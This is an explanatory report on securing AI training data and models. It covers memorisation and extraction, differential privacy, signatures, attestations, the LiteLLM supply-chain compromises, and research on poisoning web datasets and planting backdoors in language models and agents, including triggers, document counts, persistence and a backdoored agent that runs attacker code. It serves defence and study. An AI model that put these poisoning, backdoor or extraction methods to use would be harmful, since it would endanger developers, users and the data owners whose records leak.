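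The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Several fields, including intended use and evaluation metrics, were empty for all 97,940 models, although plenty of Hugging Face pages discuss both. This suggests that the tool missed the information, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction logic may have affected the results. The dataset figure is more believable, since the tool evidently can find dataset names.

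An earlier audit of the same site, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), gave a lower figure. The researchers collected 152,246 models in August 2025, covering those with at least one "like" and the models they were built from. They could link only 39,942 of these, about 26%, to a training dataset, directly or through an earlier model. They also found 12,514 distinct declared dataset names but could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site.

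They also found that 96.5% of the datasets labelled with a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache-2.0 lacked the licence text, which contains the actual permission and its conditions. Among models trained on datasets that did include the full text and a copyright notice, only 27.59% kept the notice. A company that copies "MIT" into its inventory may therefore be recording a label for a dataset that lacks the licence text, so the invoice company stores the text itself.

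Well-known research datasets can have equally poor provenance records. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical images, gave four widely used collections an average provenance score of 0.4 out of 5. Three of the four had no record of who made each annotation, when, or with what tool. The paper applies its own new standard to older datasets, and it attributes the missing records to the lack of any earlier standard that required them. Still, a hospital that trains a model on one of those three can't fill in the labels row of an inventory entry.

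None of these audits tested whether developers had used the datasets they named. Testing this would require stronger evidence, such as attestations that link a model's weights to its data.

### Is a model as sensitive as its training data?

An inventory entry also needs a classification. In NIST's advice on PR.DS-10, which covers data in use, Megas and colleagues write that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access while running. The email assistant's weights and every checkpoint would then be as confidential as the invoices.

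NSA extends the idea to outputs, saying they should generally have the same classification as the inputs. If the company applied this literally, every email the assistant drafts would be confidential, including those meant for suppliers. The company would then need a way to release them, such as having a clerk check each draft for other suppliers' details.

The case for treating a file of model weights like a store of business records depends on *memorisation*, which means that a model has encoded specific training examples in its weights. *Extraction* means getting the model to reproduce those examples in its output. A model does not keep a copy of all its training data, and much of that data leaves no recoverable trace.

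Researchers usually test for extraction by taking a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data, giving the model the first 50, and seeing whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A finer test calculates how likely the model is to do so. If the opening has $a$ tokens and the continuation has $T$, the probability of the exact continuation is

$$p = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+T} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}),$$

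where $z_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula multiplies the probabilities of each correct token, given all the tokens before it.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that one of Meta's early Llama models had a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven, of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. The usual test would have missed this because it tries only one continuation, which differed slightly from the book. Counting two near-copies as well raises the probability to at least 0.3579. They also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on a sample of Wikipedia passages, counting a passage as extractable if its probability was at least one in a thousand. They could extract 1.42% of the passages exactly and 2.57% exactly or nearly so.

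Estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise vary widely with the model, the text and the method. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of between 0.1% and 10%, and notes that repetition in the data makes memorisation more likely.

A model that reproduces a short passage may not have memorised it, because a good model can guess short passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia text that OLMo 2 32B had trained on with similar text it had never seen. Given the opening of a passage, the model produced the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones. So roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorisation. The problem is worse for names. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently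 Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found that as many as 90% of the four-token names a model reproduced did not count as memorised once the researchers allowed for how predictable the names were.

The invoice company could run the same kind of comparison. If the email assistant completes lines from a supplier's price list far more often than lines from price lists kept out of training, the company has a leak. Completing a common phrase, such as "payment due within" with "30 days", would not prove one.

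A model may still be unsafe to release even if extraction tests find nothing. In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B showed signs of having memorised book passages that it had almost no chance of producing, with probabilities in some cases around $10^{-27}$. Nobody could extract such a passage by asking for it, but someone who has the weights can calculate the probability of any text and so test a guess about what was in the training data. A company can use extraction tests to raise a model's classification, but a test that finds nothing is a poor reason to lower it.

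### Why encryption doesn't prevent extraction

Encryption protects a file from people who don't have the key. The training program needs the key to read the invoices, and whatever the model memorises from them ends up in the weights. The company can encrypt the weights too, but the server must decrypt them to run the model. A supplier could therefore email the assistant and receive another supplier's prices in the answer without opening any file, even with SC-28 working perfectly.

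Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed that large amounts of training text can be extracted from commercial models. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover the first Harry Potter book by querying four models, with no access to the weights or training files. They obtained 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around safeguards on two of the models. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

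A famous novel appears on the web many times, in whole or in part, while an invoice may appear only once in a training set. The company's risk per document is therefore probably much lower, although an invoice template or price list that recurs every month carries a risk closer to the novel's.

Training a model to refuse such requests doesn't remove what it has memorised. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning commercial models on one author's books caused them to reproduce passages from books by unrelated authors. So when the invoice company fine-tunes someone else's model, it should consider how sensitive both the original training data and its own data are.

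The cheapest precaution is to keep secrets out of the training data. The NSA recommends masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic invented ones, as the company did with bank account numbers. Masking works less well for prices, because a model can hardly learn to spot padded invoices from invented amounts.

### What differential privacy guarantees

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

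$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Training with an invoice and training without it must produce any kind of model with similar probability. $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, sets how similar the two probabilities must be, and smaller values give more privacy. $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, usually well below one divided by the number of records.

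Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain invoice was in the training data, and then obtains the full weights. If we ignore $\delta$, the weights can raise the rival's confidence to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. That is about 52% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.97% when it is 8. Real attacks usually achieve less than these worst cases. Still, a supplier who hears that a model is "differentially private" should ask for the value of $\varepsilon$.

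The supplier should also ask what counts as a record. If the guarantee covers one invoice at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the supplier has sent 300, the guarantee for all 300 together has $\varepsilon = 30$, which is too weak to be useful. The company could define a record as everything from one supplier, but it would need more noise for the same $\varepsilon$.

Adding noise makes the results less accurate. The simplest case is a published count. One invoice can change the number of fraudulent invoices by at most one, and random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to hide that change. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the published count is off by about 10 on average, which hardly matters when the true count is 2,300 but makes a count of 20 too inaccurate to be useful.

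To train a neural network with differential privacy, the program works out how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, adds the changes together and then adds noise. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu et al., 2016) measured the effect on a model that reads handwritten digits. The model's accuracy was 98.3% without differential privacy, 97% at $\varepsilon = 8$, 95% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 90% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

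Differential privacy reduces performance more in language models. Google trained VaultGemma, a small language model released in September 2025, with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the model was only about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier.

Differential privacy would be difficult to apply to the invoice screener, which most needs to learn from rare examples. A new kind of fraud that appears in only two invoices is the sort of detail it hides. The email assistant is a better candidate because it can learn to write polite emails from patterns that thousands of suppliers share.

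Even then, the guarantee covers only what the model learned in training. If the assistant can search the archive while it drafts an email, it can quote another supplier's invoice even if it memorised nothing. Megas and colleagues point out that the results of an AI search based on meaning are harder to limit than those of an ordinary database query, which can be tightly controlled. The company would have to restrict the search itself, so that an email to one supplier can draw only on that supplier's records.

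## What do data security controls stop, and what do they let through?

Megas and colleagues assign priorities under Secure to the controls in the CSF's Data Security category (PR.DS). They give priority 1 to protecting data in storage (PR.DS-01) and data in use (PR.DS-10), priority 2 to backups (PR.DS-11), and priority 3 to protecting data moving across a network (PR.DS-02).

In their advice on PR.DS-01, they list poisoning among the threats to stored data and then write, with surprising confidence, that the mitigations "remain the same as other types of software encryption and data backups". If they are right, a company that protects its payroll files well can use the same methods to protect its training data from poisoning.

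### What a signature proves

The standard defence against tampering begins with a hash. A hash alone has an obvious weakness, which is that an intruder who can replace the invoice archive can often replace the hash stored beside it. A *digital signature* fixes this. The signer keeps a private key $sk$ and publishes a matching public key $pk$. For a dataset $D$ and a hash function $H$, the signer computes

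$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, H(D))$$

and stores $\sigma$ with the data. Before training, a program takes whatever file it finds, $D'$, and runs

$$\text{Verify}(pk, H(D'), \sigma).$$

Apart from a negligible chance of forgery, the check succeeds only if $D'$ is identical to $D$ and someone with the private key made the signature. An intruder without the key can alter the archive but can't produce a valid signature for the altered version.

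Signing treats $D$ only as a string of bytes to hash. If the blue heron invoices were already in the archive when an engineer signed it, the signature is valid, and any later change to the file, including removing the poisoned invoices, would invalidate it.

NSA advises signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and recording the changes in an append-only log. One common design for such a log puts the hash of each entry into the next one:

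$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the new entry and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data. Editing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it, so an auditor who kept a copy of yesterday's latest hash can detect the edit. NSA also wants a check of the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database.

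Here is how the main controls would work at the invoice company.

| Control | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | An intruder who edits the archive after signing | Padded invoices that were there at signing |
| Append-only log | An engineer who quietly rewrites last year's labels | A new entry from anyone with permission to add one |
| Encryption in storage | A thief who copies the disk | Anyone whose account can decrypt the files |
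| Encryption in transit | Someone who alters a download on its way | A download from a server that the attacker owns |
| Access control | A clerk who tries to replace the model | A supplier who uses the invoice portal as intended |
| Backups | Disk failure, ransomware, accidental deletion | Poison that is older than the oldest backup |

Everything in the middle column also threatens payroll, and the same products deal with it there. For those threats, Megas and colleagues are right.

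Payroll has a milder form of the problem in the right-hand column, since an employee can submit a false timesheet. But a false timesheet leads to one false payment, while enough false invoices in the training data change how the model handles future invoices. Encryption and backups do not prevent this.

NSA recommends inspecting a dataset for malicious material before accepting it, and signing it on arrival. The signature then preserves the dataset as accepted, including any malicious material the inspection missed. NSA also suggests requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data, which a provider could honestly do without ever having checked.

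### Three ways to poison web data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could poison a dataset that many developers use, without poisoning any data themselves. NSA bases much of its advice about web data on their work. Whether an outsider could succeed depends on whether a trustworthy original exists to compare the data with.

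**Split-view poisoning** exploits image datasets that publishers share as lists of web addresses. The attacker changes the image at an address after the publisher has compiled the list, for example by buying a lapsed domain. Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. NSA estimates that an effective attack typically costs about $1,000, and $60 in some cases.

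The researchers tested whether shares this small could affect a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images. With a budget of $1,000 for domains, they chose 1,000 images to replace, or 0.00025% of the total. The trained model misclassified a picture of their choice 60% of the time. In a second test, they got an image safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

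The researchers also bought some of the lapsed domains and, over six months, logged more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They easily obtained valid security certificates for the domains. A user who required an encrypted connection would therefore still have received an attacker's images, over a connection that complied with PR.DS-02.

Hashes stop this attack. The publisher hashes each picture while compiling the list, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. But this check also discards a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for one collection of 3.3 million images from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the surviving pictures. Websites often resize and re-encode pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would.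 *Perceptual* hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

A hash also has to cover the right data, and somebody has to check it. One large dataset came with hashes of the web addresses and captions but not of the images. Two older face datasets did have image hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. An auditor who asked only whether each dataset had hashes would have been told yes for all three. After the researchers contacted the publishers, image hashes were added to six datasets.

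**Frontrunning poisoning** targets datasets built from regular snapshots of pages anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on official snapshots. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, it started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a fixed order. They could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if editors soon removed it from the live page.

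To estimate the damage, the researchers compared their predictions with 18 months of records on how long editors took to undo bad edits. They concluded that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles. NSA's figure of "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia" comes from this estimate but omits its caveats. The calculation leaves out bans and limits on rapid editing, which the researchers expected to keep a real attacker below 6.5%. But it also assumes only one attempt per article, and most of the other languages they checked were more vulnerable than English, with a median of 8.2%.

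Hashing doesn't protect users from vandalism that was in a Wikipedia article when the snapshot was taken. Even if Wikipedia hashed and signed every snapshot, each user would receive a verified, exact copy of the vandalised article.

An attack is harder when the bad data has to survive for longer. If Wikipedia took its snapshot in random order over 24 hours, and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, about $1 - 2.5/24$, or 90%, of articles would be safe from a malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before release, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Neither method works well for articles that few people watch. The invoice company could similarly wait six months before training on an invoice, to allow time for disputes. This would catch honest mistakes and clumsy fraud, but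 not the blue heron invoices, which are too small for anyone to dispute.

**Web crawls** are the hardest case. A crawler visits billions of pages, and its copy may be the first that anyone has kept, so there may be no clean original to hash. There are no editors either, and a page can change completely between visits for legitimate reasons. NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. It recommends that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled datasets avoid them until some trust infrastructure exists. That advice is sensible for an invoice company, but it doesn't help the developer of the language model that the company fine-tunes.

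### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, commonly 0.1%. This made large models seem hard to poison, because an outsider would have to sneak 260 million poisoned tokens into a training set of 260 billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that the share of training data that is poisoned can be the wrong thing to measure. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and some of the smaller ones on half or double the standard amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text,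 then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

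The 250 documents had much the same effect on the largest and smallest models, though they made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share about 20 times larger.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests but to comply when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This casts doubt on one of NSA's recommendations, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. The invoice company already has 412,000 invoices, and buying another 400,000 clean ones might do little to weaken an attack.

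However, the figure of 250 comes from training a model to produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could implant. Souly and colleagues say it is an open question whether the figure holds for more complex behaviours. They also leave open whether the implanted behaviour would survive the later rounds of training that turn a raw language model into a product, which they didn't test.

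In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained each one further on clean data to make it an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

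The backdoor survived when poison made up 0.1% of the text. The largest model issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request. It did so for only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to insert into the agent's input.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the number of poisoned documents for the rare string. With 2,500, ten times what Souly and colleagues needed, the attack worked on just 1.4% of prompts. With about 50,000 it worked on 0.8%, so the figures are clearly somewhat noisy, and each comes from a single training run. Even so, a harder behaviour seems to need far more than 250 documents. A 1.4% success rate might still be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the agent.

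The evidence about model size also conflicts. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse after fine-tuning. Their poison made models prefer one brand to another, without any trigger. After clean fine-tuning, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and those with 709 million or more kept under 15%. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning examples affect a model's general opinions but almost never contain an attacker's trigger, so they don't correct the backdoor. Nobody has tested either trend on models as large as today's leading ones.

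### What filtering achieves

If signatures can't tell good data from bad, a developer can try to find the bad data and remove it. Suppose an attack needs $n$ poisoned documents to reach the training set, and a filter removes a share $r$ of them. On average, the attacker has to submit

$$\frac{n}{1-r}$$

documents. For $n = 250$, the numbers are as follows.

| Share of poison removed | Documents the attacker must submit |
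|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

A program can easily write and post 25,000 web comments, but a supplier who has to send 25,000 padded invoices instead of 250 will attract attention long before finishing. The same filter could therefore be nearly useless for a web crawl and very effective for the invoice archive.

The formula also assumes that $r$ stays constant. But some developers publish their filters, so an attacker can test every document against them first and submit only those that pass.

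Graf and colleagues measured how much poison in web comments gets past ordinary filters. They replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters for format, language and quality. An attempt on a crawled page would therefore succeed about 0.13% of the time ($0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055$), so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents through.

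That figure counts every page without comments as a failed attempt. An attacker who looked for comment sections first would need only about 6,300 pages, if they all accepted the comment and the crawler revisited them. The filters weren't reacting to the poison, since pages with their natural comments got through at a similar rate (7.2%). Other developers use different filters, so their numbers would differ.

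A filter for poisoned documents must also avoid discarding too much clean data. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a filter that catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents would flag about a million. Only one in 4,000 of those would be poisoned, and there would be too many to review by hand. A web-scale developer might delete them all. The invoice company can't delete flagged data as freely, because 1% of its archive is 4,120 invoices and it has only 2,300 examples of fraud. The NSA recommends removing statistically unusual data before training, but at this company the unusual invoices are often the frauds that the model is supposed to learn from.

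How easy poison is to spot depends on how the attacker writes it. The documents that Souly and colleagues used end in random tokens, which a simple filter could catch. Hu and colleagues tested poison written as ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix that mentions in passing which command goes with which file path. This kind is harder to filter, and it worked far better than imitation conversations showing the agent misbehaving (92.7% against 3.2% for the file-path trigger). Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison to be a real defence, and NSA calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

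Graf and colleagues suggest checking where text came from as well as what it contains. A developer could remove comments before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare two crawls of a page and treat newly added user comments as riskier. These measures are more promising because they depend on who could write to the page, which an attacker can't change by writing better text.

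### Voting among separately trained models

Filtering offers no guarantee against data poisoning. A developer can get one by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part, and deciding every answer by a vote among the models. This works even if nobody can identify the poisoned data.

A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can influence only one model. Assume the worst, which is that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. Switching the vote from the winning answer to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. With $k$ poisoned examples, the lead shrinks by at most $2k$. If $V_1$ models vote for the winner and $V_2$ for the runner-up, the answer is therefore safe whenever

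$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

For 250 poisoned examples, the lead has to be at least 501, which requires at least 501 models, all of which must agree if there are exactly 501. If the invoice company split its archive 501 ways, each model would learn from about 822 invoices, of which only four or five would be fraudulent, too few for a model to learn to recognise fraud. The company would also have to run 501 models on every invoice it received.

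A smaller guarantee is more realistic. With 25 models, each would train on 16,480 invoices, including about 92 frauds. If 23 of the 25 agreed, ten poisoned invoices could not change the decision.

The company could get a much stronger guarantee from the same 25 models by putting all of a supplier's invoices into the same part. Then $k$ would count dishonest suppliers, not invoices, and the blue heron supplier would control at most one vote however many invoices it sent. The company would have to stop suppliers from registering under several names, but it should be checking their identities anyway. The guarantee still wouldn't cover an attacker who can write to every part, such as an intruder in the account that runs the cleaning scripts, or poison in an existing model that all 25 started from.

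Language models complicate the method, because changing one word of an answer affects every word after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, deal with this by separating two guarantees. *Stability* means poisoning can't change the answer at all. *Validity* means it can't produce a particular harmful answer, though it may still cause harmless rewording. The owner of an agent that makes payments usually cares about validity.

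In their tests of actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The proven guarantees are more modest. One of their main results, over 90% validity for passages of 20 tokens or more, allows for nine poisoned examples. They also say the time needed to run so many models remains an unsolved problem. Training takes little extra computation, since each model sees only a fraction of the data. Voting looks practical for a small classifier with known contributors, but not yet for a large language model trained on the web.

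### Is a sudden change an attack?

Some poison will get past these controls, so companies also watch deployed models for signs of it. But models also get worse for innocent reasons. One is *data drift*, in which the data a model receives gradually or suddenly stops resembling the data it learned from. The NSA's rule for telling drift from an attack is that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

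It isn't hard to find examples of all four combinations.

| | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Inflation raises the average invoice | A data feed switches from miles to kilometres |
| Poisoning | A supplier pads invoices for a year | An intruder adds 1,000 false repair reports overnight |

The switch from miles to kilometres is one of NSA's own examples of drift, and it would happen in an instant.

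Backdoors are a bigger problem for the rule because they may cause no visible change. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues trained wrote normally when the trigger was absent. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The company could check the invoice screener's accuracy every day and notice no problem until the large bill arrived.

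The rule does better against an attacker who only wants to make the model worse, but even that attacker can choose to go slowly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different amounts of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed

$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\epsilon^a,$$

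where $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. This is a smooth curve, with no point at which performance suddenly collapses. An attacker who added a little more poison before each retraining could expect a slow decline that looks just like drift. (Halder and colleagues trained each model with a fixed share of poison, so they didn't test this directly.)

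NSA's rule is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, since a sudden change usually means that something has broken, whether or not anyone attacked it. But it's a poor reason to dismiss a gradual change. It's more useful to check who supplied the data that changed. If invoices from hundreds of unrelated suppliers have crept up by 4%, inflation is a likely cause. If the change comes from one supplier, or from a group that registered in the same week, someone should call them. The company can check this only if its records link each invoice to the account that submitted it.

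### Recovering from poisoned data

Megas and colleagues give AI-specific advice on backups under PR.DS-11. They recommend keeping protected and regularly tested copies of validated models, clean training datasets and configuration files, so that an organisation can recover quickly from poisoning.

The hard part of recovering from data poisoning is knowing which dataset is clean. After a ransomware attack, by contrast, the damage is obvious and yesterday's backup is probably fine. The blue heron supplier sent padded invoices for a year before profiting from the attack. If the company keeps backups for 90 days, all of them contain the poisoned invoices, and restoring the latest would bring those invoices back.

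An append-only log is more useful here than a stack of backups, because it lets the company rebuild the dataset without one contributor. Recovery might go like this:

1. Stop adding feedback to the training data, and send all invoices to human reviewers.
2. Use the log to find everything the supplier submitted, and anything from related accounts.
3. Rebuild the dataset from the raw entries, leaving those out.
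4. Retrain every model that depends on the archive, starting from a copy that has never seen it.
5. Test the new models, including on invoices with "blue heron" in the reference line, before putting them to use.

The fourth step rules out fine-tuning the current screener on the corrected archive, a tempting option because it would cost less. For a developer who trains large language models from scratch, the difference in cost could be enormous.

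Further training on clean data can weaken backdoors, but the evidence that it removes them is poor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter agent worked 100% of the time at first and 40% after fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples. After a further round of clean training by trial and error, it worked 44% of the time, which is still often enough to be useful to an attacker submitting false bills. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted hardly weakened. It worked 92.0% of the time after the first round of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

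Backups need protection from whatever caused the problem, so at least one copy should be kept where no account in the pipeline can change it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agents carry a hidden instruction to delete everything they can reach. If the agents' accounts can also alter the backups, restoring from them may fail or bring the hidden instruction back. Matsuoka found no public report of a complete attack like this, but keeping a protected copy takes little effort and is a long-familiar precaution against ransomware.

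All of this assumes the poison was in the company's own data. If it came with the language model the company fine-tuned, the company has no clean version to go back to. It would have to start again with another developer's model, and without good records of that model's training data, it couldn't rule out that the new developer had trained on the same documents.

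## Can a trained model be traced to approved data and code?

The invoice company's inventory lists screener 4.1 as trained on version 7 of the archive, but the weights file is a long list of numbers, and nothing in it confirms this. An engineer might have trained the model on version 6 by mistake, or someone might have replaced the weights afterwards. To trace the model to approved data and code, the company needs evidence from the time of the training run.

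### Recording a training run

Evidence that a trained model came from approved data and code usually takes the form of an *attestation*, a signed statement that a person or system carried out a particular step on particular inputs. Software developers already use attestations for *builds*, which turn source code into a program that users can install. The open project in-toto defines a format for attestations, with a *subject* (the files in question, identified by their hashes) and a *predicate* (the claims about them). Another open project, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), defines what the claims about a build should include and how well the build system must protect them.

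A training run fits the same format, with the weights as the output and the dataset as one of the inputs. An attestation for screener 4.1 might contain the following.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Invoice screener 4.1, weights file, SHA-256 hash beginning 91d4b7 |
| Type of claim | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| Process | Fine-tuning, using the company's training recipe 12 |
| Settings | Three passes over the data; random seed 1107; each fraudulent example repeated five times |
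| Input: data | Supplier invoices, version 7, hash beginning 5e0c71 |
| Input: code | Training scripts, hash beginning c83a10 |
| Input: original model | Weights downloaded from the developer, hash beginning 0f62de |
| Input: software | Image of the operating system and libraries, hash beginning 77b9e4 |
| Builder | The company's training service |
| Run | Started 3 September 2026 at 21:04, finished 4 September at 05:37 |
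| By-products | Hashes of the training log and of each checkpoint |
| Signature | Made by the training service with a key that engineers cannot read |

Before deployment, a program can check the model in three steps:

1. Verify the signature with the training service's public key.
2. Hash the weights file and compare the result with the subject.
3. Look up every input's hash in the company's lists of approved data, code and models.

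Replaced weights would fail the second step, and a model trained on version 6 would fail the third if the company had withdrawn its approval of that version.

Tracing a model this way depends on who fills in the attestation. At SLSA's build level 1, the attestation only has to exist, so an engineer could write it by hand. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service must also keep the signing key away from the steps that users define and stop one run from interfering with another. An engineer could still run a malicious training script at level 3 but couldn't forge the record of which script ran.

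A level 3 service must record every setting that users supply, but SLSA requires only a best effort to list other inputs, which would include the dataset. This gap matters more for models than for other software. If a training script downloads an extra file halfway through, the attestation could omit the file and still meet level 3. The company can prevent this by cutting off the training program's network access and giving it only the listed files.

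Like a signature on the dataset, even a complete attestation wouldn't reveal the blue heron fraud.

### Signing the finished model

Someone who downloads a published model may never see its training attestation, but can check that the files are the ones the developer released. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models. A model is usually a folder containing several weights files, settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. The signing tool hashes each file, lists the hashes, signs the list and saves the result as a separate file. Signing the whole folder makes sense because an attacker can change how a model behaves by editing only its settings.

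The signer can use an ordinary private key, but a thief who copies that key can sign anything until someone notices. Sigstore, a free signing service that the specification supports, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links the account to a new key and expires within minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public append-only log, where the developer can check for signatures it didn't make. A company that wants to keep its models out of a public log can use its own key instead.

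### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source program that many AI developers use to send requests to different companies' models. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. Checking where the release came from would have exposed the first attack but probably not the second.

The March attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its builds. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash. When attackers published a malicious version, LiteLLM's build system ran it, which exposed the system's credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the attackers then seem to have bypassed the release pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. The malware collected passwords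 and access keys from the computers that installed it.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes, but LiteLLM's notice gives an exposure of about 40 minutes.

An attestation check could have caught the malicious uploads, because they didn't come from LiteLLM's normal release process. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for publishing attestations only after the attack. Users could also have protected themselves with a *lock file*, which lists the exact version and hash of every package an application may install. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version available. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, used fixed versions and was not affected. LiteLLM itself had failed to apply control SI-07 to the scanner.

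LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, according to its *v1.83.0*. It also began adding SLSA attestations so that users could, in its words, "independently verify that a release came from us".

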